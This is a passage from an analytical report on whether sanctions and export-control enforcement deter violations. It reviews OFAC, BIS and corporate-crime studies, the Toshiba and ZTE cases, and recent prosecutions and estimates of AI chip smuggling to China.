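Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley (2026), in *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience*, tried to isolate the damage to a company's reputation, meaning any loss in market value beyond the penalty itself. They examined 74 OFAC announcements about listed financial companies between 2003 and 2023. OFAC cases suit this purpose because the agency keeps an investigation confidential and then releases the facts and the penalty together. Nasdaq, for instance, cooperated with OFAC for years over an Armenian subsidiary's dealings with Iran, but its filings in the year before the announcement did not mention a possible penalty. BIS cases often become public in stages. Seagate told investors about the proposed charges nearly six months before its settlement, so its share price on the day of the settlement is a poor measure of how investors reacted to the case.

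Across all 74 announcements, Berkowitz and colleagues found no reputational loss. They then split the sample by how often Americans had searched Google for "OFAC" in the preceding month. When searches were at or above the median, companies with larger penalties lost value beyond the penalty. The extra loss was 1.9 times the penalty within two trading days either side of the announcement and 6.2 times within nine days. The estimates for one and five days were too imprecise to rule out no loss. The researchers found no sign of a reputational loss when searches were below the median.

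The three biggest penalties in the data, against Lloyds, ING and HSBC, came when few people were searching for OFAC, and adding them to the quiet periods did not change the result. This fits poorly with the theory behind whale hunting, which is that very large fines attract attention by themselves. But investors are not the most important audience, and compliance officers may study a case that shareholders ignore. A retired risk officer at National Australia Bank said that the sum Lloyds set aside was "riveting".

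The result comes from only 22 announcements with larger penalties and high search interest, so a few unusual weeks on the stock market could have produced it. The size of the effect is also doubtful. The summary statistics put the standard deviation of abnormal returns over the longest window, 19 trading days, at 0.084%, but bank shares often move by more than that in an hour. The true figure is presumably 8.4%, and if the same error affected the main calculations, the multiples could be badly wrong.

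Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that American financial companies spent an average of about $11.1 million each on compliance in 2022, more than three times OFAC's average penalty against such companies that year. Firms evidently fear more than OFAC's fines. But the spending also covers compliance with laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, which other agencies enforce with much larger penalties, so it would probably continue even if OFAC closed.

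OFAC seems to consider publicity when it chooses penalties. Preble and Early (2023), in *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations*, analysed its actions against 207 companies from 2010 to 2021. They scored each company's prominence by size, stock market listing, place in the Fortune Global 500 and brand strength. The most prominent American companies received penalties 5.2 times as large, on average, as the least prominent. Among foreign companies, the ratio was more than 18.

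Preble and Early argue that a famous company's punishment is easier to remember and does more damage to its reputation, so it should deter others more effectively. But their statistics cover how OFAC sets penalties, not how other companies respond. They would be the same if OFAC had fined famous companies heavily and no other company had paid attention. A summary published by WITA, a trade association in Washington, also criticizes the lack of evidence on how other companies respond.

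### Looking for hidden sales in share prices

In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara (2007) looked for illegal sales that appear in no trade record. They reasoned that well-informed investors may know which arms makers are breaking an embargo, even if governments do not, so those investors' trades should reveal something about who profits when a war gets worse.

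When fighting worsens in a country under a United Nations arms embargo, shares in a company that obeys the embargo should stay flat or fall, because the embargo will probably last longer and delay the company's lawful sales there. Shares in a company that sells there illegally should rise, because it gains customers and has fewer competitors for as long as the embargo lasts.

DellaVigna and La Ferrara tested this on 153 arms makers. They picked 18 sudden events between 1990 and 2005 in eight countries under embargo, such as a failed rebel attack on the government of Sierra Leone in January 1999, and measured the companies' abnormal stock returns over the three days around each one. Taken together, the companies' stocks showed no significant reaction.

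The average combined two opposite reactions to worsening fighting. Companies based in countries with little corruption lost value, while those in countries with more corruption gained over 1%. The same pattern appeared in 13 or 14 of the 18 events and was stronger for smaller companies, to which an illegal contract would matter more. It did not appear when fighting got worse in countries without an embargo, which counts against the idea that investors simply expected higher demand for weapons everywhere.

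These results suggest that embargoes restrain companies that have a lot to lose from breaking them. DellaVigna and La Ferrara treat corruption, secrecy about arms sales and a weak press as signs that a violation would do a company little legal or reputational harm. But more corrupt countries differ in many other ways, including which governments they are friendly with and how closely their arms makers work with the state. The study can't show whether larger fines, more inspections or a freer press would do most to stop a company in such a country from breaking an embargo.

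The study also infers illegal sales from share price movements rather than observing them. It flagged 19 companies whose shares repeatedly moved in the suspicious direction, but it could not check them directly because none of the few violators UN investigators had identified was publicly traded. It did find more suspicious movements in conflicts where the UN had produced more documents about enforcing the embargo.

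The same method could be applied to export controls. If BIS unexpectedly tightened the rules on a Chinese chip maker, a supplier secretly selling to it might gain value while law-abiding competitors lost value. But the method would work only for listed companies with a large share of their business at stake, so it would miss the private trading firms that handle much of the diversion.

### Lessons from other corporate crime

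Researchers have much more evidence on pollution, workplace safety, fraud and price-fixing than on export controls. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of legal measures against corporate crime. They sorted the measures into new laws, punishment, regulatory policy, and combinations of measures. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and the result varied with the type of study and how it measured the effect. Combinations deterred both companies and individuals more consistently.

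Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) use "regulatory policy" broadly in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier version of the review, to cover inspections, agency resources and deregulation. They class warning letters and orders to stop a practice separately, as non-punitive actions. Schell-Busey and colleagues think the most promising policies combine regular inspections with educating the industry or cooperating with it, an approach they compare to responsive regulation.

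Most estimates for punishment in the 2014 review pointed towards deterrence. Few were statistically significant, but that does not mean punishment fails. For example, an estimate that fines reduce violations by 10%, with a margin of error of 15 percentage points, would be consistent with either a useful effect or none. Simpson and colleagues had enough data to calculate an average effect for only 19 of the 40 categories they had planned to examine.

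The ranking of measures is also uncertain. A 2014 review found that regulatory policy had a consistent effect only on individuals, with conflicting results for companies. In 2016, much the same team found a significant effect on companies. The 2014 review also found larger effects in studies with weaker designs, such as those that did not adjust for other differences between firms, so some of the apparent benefit of all these policies may come from poor methods.

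Audits of export paperwork may prevent less than factory inspections, because an exporter can hide a customer. The evidence for combining measures may apply more readily to export controls, since export violations also range from ignorant mistakes to fraud.

The most convincing study of publicity, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020), comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that inspects workplaces, began sending press releases to local media when it imposed a penalty of $40,000 or more. This cutoff created something close to an experiment. A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in a press release. Any difference in how neighbouring companies behaved afterwards should be due to the publicity.

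An OSHA press release about one workplace led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The effect weakened with distance but reached as far as 50 kilometres. Fewer workers were also hurt. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement.

This is strong evidence for general deterrence, and better than any available on export controls, because Johnson measured violations directly and had a credible comparison group. It also suggests that publicity, rather than larger fines, deterred violations, since companies on either side of the cutoff paid almost the same amount.

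Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved safety to avoid a costly reaction from their workers, and the effect was much larger where unions were strong. This mechanism may not apply to export controls, because workers care much less about whether a machine goes to a company on the Entity List than about whether it might injure them. The audience for an export penalty is more likely to be a supplier, a bank or a compliance officer. Even a well-publicised penalty can fail to persuade a firm, as Seagate's did at Bosch.

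### Toshiba Machine and the Japanese reforms

The statistical studies provide little evidence about what happens inside a punished company or its industry. Two well-known cases provide some, though neither has a comparison group.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker half owned by the electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell four large computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union. The machines could shape ships' propellers, and American officials believed they helped Soviet submarines run more quietly. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied computers and software. COCOM, the Western allies' export control group, banned such sales. Toshiba Machine admitted it had known the deal was illegal, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

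The Soviet Union had been using the machines for years before the sale became public in 1987. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* gives conflicting accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of a trading firm tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then contacted COCOM in Paris.

Toshiba Machine's punishment in court was much lighter than the other consequences of the case. In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court, in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others*, fined the company 2 million yen, or about $16,000, on a sale worth $17 million, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, the Japanese trade ministry barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the US Congress banned its products for three years.

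Japan also rewrote its rules, raising the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three, according to Timewell, a Japanese company that writes about export compliance. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the trade ministry required exporters to submit their original contracts, make every contract subject to government approval and set up an internal compliance programme. According to a later assessment published by the National Academies, Japan's system was as thorough as that of any COCOM member.

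Companies across Japan therefore adopted compliance programmes after one of them got into trouble, but mainly because the ministry told them to. The $16,000 fine cannot explain their response. The threat of losing the American market may have frightened exporters, and it certainly put pressure on the Japanese government. New laws, closer supervision and fear of American retaliation all came within about a year, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The case fits the meta-analysis's finding on combined measures better than it fits a theory about the size of fines.

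The reforms did not prevent every deliberate violation. In November 2006 Mitutoyo, a leading maker of precision measuring machines, admitted exporting some to Malaysia without permission, according to Quality Magazine. Staff had used software to understate the machines' accuracy so that they appeared not to need a licence. One had gone to the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for the Khan network. Firms also still make simple mistakes. Timewell attributes most Japanese violations in fiscal year 2024 to weak internal controls and a failure to classify products, and notes that customs audits after shipment uncovered 59% of them.

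### ZTE and the denial order

ZTE received a far heavier punishment for its sales to Iran and still broke its promises. BIS put the company on the Entity List in March 2016 but soon suspended the restrictions during negotiations. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and pay $892 million to the Justice Department, BIS and OFAC. BIS suspended a further $300 million penalty and a seven-year denial order on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement.

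ZTE had told BIS that it would dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others by cutting their bonuses or reprimanding them. It dismissed the four and assured BIS in writing that it had disciplined the others, but it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. ZTE admitted this in early 2018, and in April BIS activated the denial order.

American companies could no longer supply ZTE, which depended on Qualcomm's chips and Google's software for its phones. Within a month, ZTE announced that its main business had stopped. President Trump then said he was working with President Xi Jinping to get the company "back into business, fast". In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and fund a BIS-chosen compliance team for ten years. BIS lifted the denial order in July.

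The $892 million penalty, which was larger than ZTE's annual profit, may have stopped the illegal exports without persuading managers to punish colleagues who had carried out company policy. The 2018 breach concerned bonuses, missing reprimands and false statements, not new sales to Iran. Even so, ZTE's managers were willing to lie to BIS, which could shut the company down. This suggests they doubted either that the agency would find out or that it would act.

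The denial order got results in weeks that the fine had not achieved in a year. Much of its power came from ZTE's dependence on American parts, and the same order would do little to a company that can buy everything it needs in China. The order was also almost too severe to use, because a permanent ban would have threatened about 75,000 jobs in China, and American suppliers would have lost a customer that spent more than $2 billion a year with them. Because Trump intervened, the next large company in the same position has some reason to expect a reprieve. A threat of closure works best if the company believes it, which is less likely when closure would hurt so many others.

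ZTE's second settlement came close to what advocates of combined measures recommend, because BIS chose people to monitor the company from inside and kept a ten-year denial order in reserve. It would be useful to know whether ZTE's sales staff began refusing orders they would once have accepted.

### An experiment for BIS

BIS could learn more from a well-designed experiment than from another decade of large cases. In a talk on *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2022) said the ideal test would be for OSHA to assign press releases to violators at random. BIS can't easily copy this, because it completes only a few dozen administrative cases a year and trade lawyers across the country read about all of them. It could instead randomly choose which exporters to contact.

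Suppose BIS picked 1,740 exporters and divided them at random into four equal groups. It would send the first group a detailed account of a recent penalty in their industry, with a warning that it was looking for similar cases. The second group would get free training and help classifying their products. The third would get both, and the fourth would get nothing until the experiment was over. A year later, auditors who did not know which group each company was in would examine a random sample of its sales, including emails with customers.

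If 10% of companies given no help or warning had made an unlicensed export, groups of 435 companies would give an 80% chance of detecting a policy that cut the rate to 5%. The total number of companies would be slightly below the number of end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal year 2025, although a full audit takes much longer than a visit to a buyer. If the policy instead cut the rate from 2% to 1%, each group would need about 2,300 companies.

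The auditors should also count lawful sales that companies refused. A warning that halved violations but caused firms to drop a third of their lawful Chinese customers would be much less attractive than training that halved them without losing any lawful customers. Trade statistics cannot show this difference.

The experiment would test warnings and assistance but not the size of the fine, since no agency could fairly set fines at random. If Congress doubles the maximum penalty for dual-use violations but leaves the penalties for arms exports alone, researchers could estimate the effect of the higher maximum by comparing the two groups of exporters before and after the change. If random audits found that the share of dual-use exporters with a violation fell from 10% to 7%, while the share of arms exporters with one fell from 9% to 8%, the best estimate of the effect would be a reduction of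 two percentage points. The audits would have to begin before the law changed, because nobody could reconstruct the earlier violation rate afterwards.

Audits won't catch a broker who keeps false books, but a test purchase might. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used a similar approach when they emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, posing as consultants who wanted to stay anonymous. They randomly varied the information they gave about rules and penalties. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. BIS agents could send similar enquiries to distributors of controlled electronics in Hong Kong, Dubai and Kuala Lumpur, and compare how many agreed to sell to an obviously suspicious buyer in the months before and after a well-publicised arrest.

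## Do prosecutions stop illegal trade or redirect it? Missile parts, Russia and AI chips

When agents arrest a broker, the broker's customers still want the goods. Suppose the authorities shut down a network that supplies 20% of an illegal trade. The trade shrinks by 20% if nobody replaces the network, but by only 5% if rivals pick up three-quarters of its business. The number of arrests can be the same in both cases, so to learn whether prosecutions work, researchers have to estimate the whole trade before and after, including the undetected part.

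### A broker nobody could arrest

Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee, allegedly supplied Iran's missile programme for years while the United States tried to stop him. The Treasury sanctioned his company in 2006, the Manhattan district attorney indicted him in 2009, and federal prosecutors announced new charges in April 2014, along with a $5 million reward. They alleged that he had made 165 dollar transactions since 2006, worth about $8.5 million in all, through front companies, which meant he could trade through another company when Washington listed one.

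China does not extradite its citizens, so the charges did not bring Li before an American court. Prosecutors could still reach his dollar payments because they passed through banks in the United States. They seized about $6.9 million that they linked to his companies, roughly four-fifths of the value of the transactions in the indictment. An indictment can therefore cost a broker a lot of money even if he stays at home, but he may simply respond by asking for payment in another currency.

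### Goods that reached Russia through other countries

The evidence on rerouting is better for Russia, because the trade was large enough to show up in official statistics. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries stopped selling it a long list of goods. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that Western exports to the Caucasus and Central Asia then rose sharply, especially for products that sanctions barred from Russia. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of goods useful on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the sanctions.

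Those figures measure Russia's spending, so they understate the effect of the controls if prices rose. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of controlled goods sold from China to Russia rose by about 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold to other countries. If prices rose that much for everything Russia bought, spending 10% less would have bought about half as many goods. This is only a rough guide because the studies cover different periods and products, but it suggests that rerouting can be widespread and still costly.

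None of this isolates the effect of prosecutions, because the sanctions changed at the same time. The single act of enforcement followed by the clearest drop in trade was a threat against banks. In December 2023 President Biden said that foreign banks could lose access to the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Turkish and Chinese exports of the most sensitive goods to Russia fell in the following months. A trader can replace a front company in days, but finding another bank willing to handle the payments is much harder.

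### Operation Gatekeeper

Prosecutors won their first conviction for diverting AI chips in October 2025, when Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They made the case public that December as part of Operation Gatekeeper, which they describe in the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

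Hao Global had been inactive for a decade before it started buying chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. It worked from a vacant office suite. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of its chips reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, said investigators had kept about $100 million more from going overseas.

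The operation led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that Gong hired workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China.

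The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that on the day prosecutors announced the operation, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling a chip that other companies would soon be able to sell to some Chinese buyers with a licence. Such reversals give potential smugglers less reason to expect current rules to last.

### The Super Micro case

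In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a large Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its co-founder and a board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

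The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often use that total to describe this as a $2.5 billion smuggling case. The indictment says that most of the servers went to China, but it gives a value for only one period, from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there.

Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the purchases grew, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as though the buyer had enough data-centre space. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say the inspectors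 were looking at dummy servers, some of which reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection that December.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling goods, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that his plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

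Super Micro's shareholders still lost about $6.1 billion when the shares fell 33% the day after the announcement, according to The Standard's *Super Micro sued by shareholders over China-related criminal case against co-founder, others* (2026). That is more than the maximum civil penalty, which would have been about $5 billion even if all $2.5 billion of the sales had been illegal. Part of the fall must reflect sales that investors no longer expected, so not all of it was punishment. But the directors of other server makers will have noticed it, and they can stop a suspicious order much more easily than a prosecutor can.

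### Earthmade and the cases abroad

On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI technology to the Chinese government. Prosecutors accuse him of giving server manufacturers false papers that named customers in Malaysia and Singapore. At the time, exporters did not need a licence to send the servers to either country.

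One order in the indictment was for 27 servers with H100 chips, costing about $7.6 million in total. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) dates the alleged conduct to 2023 and 2024. By the time of the arrest, the buyers could have been using the chips for two years.

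Other governments have begun to bring cases. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the servers. Prosecutors said the case involved $390 million of transactions. Singapore does not consider itself bound to enforce American export rules, so a lie to the seller gives its prosecutors a firmer basis for a case than the shipment itself. In Taiwan, the Keelung prosecutors' office indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

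| Case | Alleged period | Scale | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston | October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million exported or attempted; about $50 million reached China | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan, Operation Gatekeeper | To late 2025 | More than $30 million seized in New Jersey | Charged, December 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | October 2022 to July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025 |
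| Janford Realtor, Tampa | To 2025 | About 400 A100 chips | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Super Micro, New York | October 2023 to December 2025 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted within weeks | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Liaw denies the charges; Chang at large |
| Earthmade, Los Angeles | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million | Lui charged, September 2026 |
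| Singapore | 2023 to 2024 | $390 million | Three people charged with fraud, February 2025 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | To 2026 | 74 of 130 servers | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |

American prosecutors have also charged three people with trying to buy chips for China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Conviction is not guaranteed in these cases. EconoTimes reviewed five of the American prosecutions, involving 14 defendants, and found guilty pleas and judgments but also a ruling that excluded key evidence.

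A total of the values in the column would be misleading because it would mix purchases, attempts, seizures and completed shipments, and because the only amounts a defendant has clearly admitted are small compared with those alleged.

### Sentences and profits

On June 12, 2026, a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The defendant appears to be the Chinese national living in Southern California who pleaded guilty that January over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). The extra day can shorten the time a defendant serves, because federal prisoners earn time off for good conduct only on sentences longer than a year.

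Smuggling chips can be very profitable. Epoch AI lists one set of chips that cost $50 million from the manufacturer and sold in China for $103 million, a markup of 106%, and another that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. At those markups, a group that smuggled $20 million of chips would make a gross profit of between $5.6 million and about $21 million. The lower figure is more than $15,000 for each day of a 366-day sentence. If only a quarter of smugglers are found, as Epoch assumes for diverted computing power, the expected sentence is about three months.

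The comparison leaves out two factors that have opposite effects on deterrence. A convicted smuggler can forfeit the proceeds as well as lose a year of freedom, so the profit may disappear. But the defendant may never have received most of that profit. Chinese money financed Hsu's purchases, and a Houston court could not reach the people who sent it. When a network can hire another intermediary for a modest share of the profit, a long sentence for the first one mostly raises the fee the next one will charge.

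Nvidia takes a different view. After Lui's arrest, a spokesperson said the case showed that smuggling was "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically", according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. The technical claim has some merit, because Nvidia provides no support for diverted products and a large cluster of chips is hard to run without that support.

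The economic part depends on how often shipments get through. Suppose a smuggler pays $10 million for servers and resells them for $15 million, which is at the low end of the markups Epoch considers typical. The smuggler makes $5 million if the shipment arrives and loses $10 million if agents seize it, so the trade loses money on average only if agents seize more than one shipment in three. At a resale price of $20 million, they would have to seize more than half. Nothing in the public record suggests that agents seize anywhere near a third of shipments. CNAS estimated that smugglers in just three reported cases netted about $140 million, and it put the annual budget for export enforcement at $55 million.

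Smuggling was probably a losing proposition for Sun and Hsu. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to say so, because its sales are more likely to face tighter rules if people believe smuggling is common.

### How many chips reached China?

Court cases cover only detected smuggling. In April 2026, Epoch estimated that smugglers had moved hardware with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered the country.

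Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. One used indictments and press investigations about chips diverted from lawful supply chains in 2024 and 2025, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then lowered the total because some allegations will prove false and some missing chips may be outside China, and raised it to account for undetected diversion.

A rough version of the calculation gives a similar answer. The Super Micro servers represent about 141,000 H100-equivalents, the missing chips at the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed about 111,000, and all the other cases about 28,000. If three-quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of the Megaspeed chips reached China, the total is about 190,000. Epoch assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to roughly 150,000. If that is a quarter of the chips smuggled, the true figure is about 600,000. Epoch's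 simulation, which varies each of these numbers, gives a middle estimate of 530,000 for this side.

The resale estimate starts with sellers in China, who can sell these chips legally and have to be visible enough for customers to find them. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. If 75 sellers averaged 2,000 chips each a year, they would sell 150,000 a year. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the total would be about 183,000 a year. The full model uses a wide range for each input, and its middle estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years.

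Two features of the method make me-too confidence unwise.

The rough agreement between the two sides is weaker support than it looks, because both draw on several of the same press investigations and Epoch accepts that some of the same chips probably appear twice. Averaging the two also narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated. About nine-tenths of the known diversion comes from Super Micro and Megaspeed. The Super Micro case has produced one guilty plea, while the Megaspeed case rests on press reports. If the missing Megaspeed chips were found in a warehouse, the known total would fall to about 170,000.

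CNAS made an estimate for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended it to 2025. The figures in brackets are 90% ranges.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
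| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Two of these three estimates draw on the third. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. CNAS's search of three Chinese online marketplaces provides a more independent check. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips, and the stock that sellers claimed to hold implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't yet have.

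Another clue is that Malaysia's imports of AI processors and servers rose steeply in 2025, and some analysts suspect that part of the equipment went on to China. Suppose a country imports 100,000 chips, openly re-exports 20,000 and has 50,000 running in data centres. Like Megaspeed's missing chips, the other 30,000 are not necessarily in China. Malaysia was building data centres very quickly at the time, so such a gap is a poor basis for estimating how many chips reached China.

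### Why smuggling rose in 2025

By Epoch's middle estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled. Computing power grew faster because smugglers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each more than twice as powerful as an H100. Epoch's ranges for the two years overlap, so smuggling might have grown much less, or not at all.

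Prosecutions had hardly begun, so it would be wrong to conclude that they failed. Agents arrested Hsu in May 2025, and the first conviction came in October. The Super Micro and Earthmade charges followed in 2026. In early 2025, a smuggler deciding whether to fill an order could have known about the arrests in Singapore, but no one was in an American prison for diverting AI chips.

A rule change probably had a larger effect on illegal trade that year. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Losing that supply gave buyers a new reason to seek other sources, and the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July. The burst of shipments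 described in the Super Micro indictment falls in the same weeks. But Blackwell servers were also becoming available that spring, which could explain the timing of the shipments instead.

Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. Since January 2026, BIS has considered H200 sales to China case by case. Lawful H200 sales should reduce demand for smuggled chips of the same generation. They will have less effect on demand for Blackwell chips, which are faster and which Chinese buyers still cannot lawfully import.

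Smuggling may therefore have fallen in 2026 for reasons unrelated to the arrests, though the arrests could matter too. If all the Super Micro servers reached China, they amount to about a fifth of Epoch's middle estimate for the two years. If the allegations against Liaw are true, his arrest should have removed more of the trade than several cases against shell companies like Hao Global, which are easy to replace. Few people can get a large manufacturer to release shipments that its compliance staff have stopped.

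Case counts will not show for some time whether prosecutions reduce smuggling, because cases come to light after a delay. Suppose smuggling continues at the same rate every year, and each year's cases become public evenly over the following three years. Only a third of a given year's cases would be public one year later, so steady trade would look as if it had fallen by two-thirds. The Earthmade charges fit this pattern because they added more than $300 million to the known total for 2023 and 2024 five months after Epoch published its estimate.

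Prices in China would be more useful. If arrests make smuggled chips harder to get, fewer will be on sale and they will cost more. If lawful H200s have met some of the demand, fewer will be on sale, but at lower prices. If new brokers have replaced the old ones, neither price nor quantity should change much. Researchers could repeat the CNAS search every month, record the asking price for each model, and see what happened around March 2026, when prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. The one early clue is discouraging for enforcement. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be unlikely in a severe shortage.

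### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS issued an interim rule that affects the countries through which most of these servers allegedly passed. Advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil will need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, EconoTimes reports. The rule takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it, and some companies then have 90 days to comply with certain requirements, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS is taking comments for 60 days, so the details may change.

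The licence requirement would have made a difference in the Earthmade case. In 2024, a manufacturer that believed the servers were going to Kuala Lumpur did not need to ask BIS for a licence. Under the new rule it would have to apply, name the customer and wait for a decision, which would give officials a chance to notice that the customer has no data centre. The requirement might also have applied to the Super Micro orders, since Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* places the buyer in Thailand.

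How much this helps depends on whether anyone examines the applications. BIS rarely checks buyers before it grants a licence, and it will now receive many more applications for honest sales to the five countries. The requirement would not have stopped Hsu, who bought his chips inside the United States, which is not an export, and then lied about what was in the boxes. Smugglers who rely on a plausible foreign customer may look for one in a sixth country, as Russia's suppliers did. Each move takes them time and money, but BIS then has to extend the list again.

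The other half of the rule concerns a lawful alternative to smuggling. A Chinese company that wanted Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. The rule restricts such rentals only above a threshold of roughly 760 H100s.

That does not affect small rentals. A start-up could still rent 500 H100s in Malaysia to adapt an existing model, while a company renting 1,776, the number Epoch attributes to Hao Global, would cross the threshold. Because the licence covers the chips, not the rental, it most directly affects data centres that are still buying equipment. The exporter may also know nothing about the tenants, who may sign their contracts long after the chips arrive.

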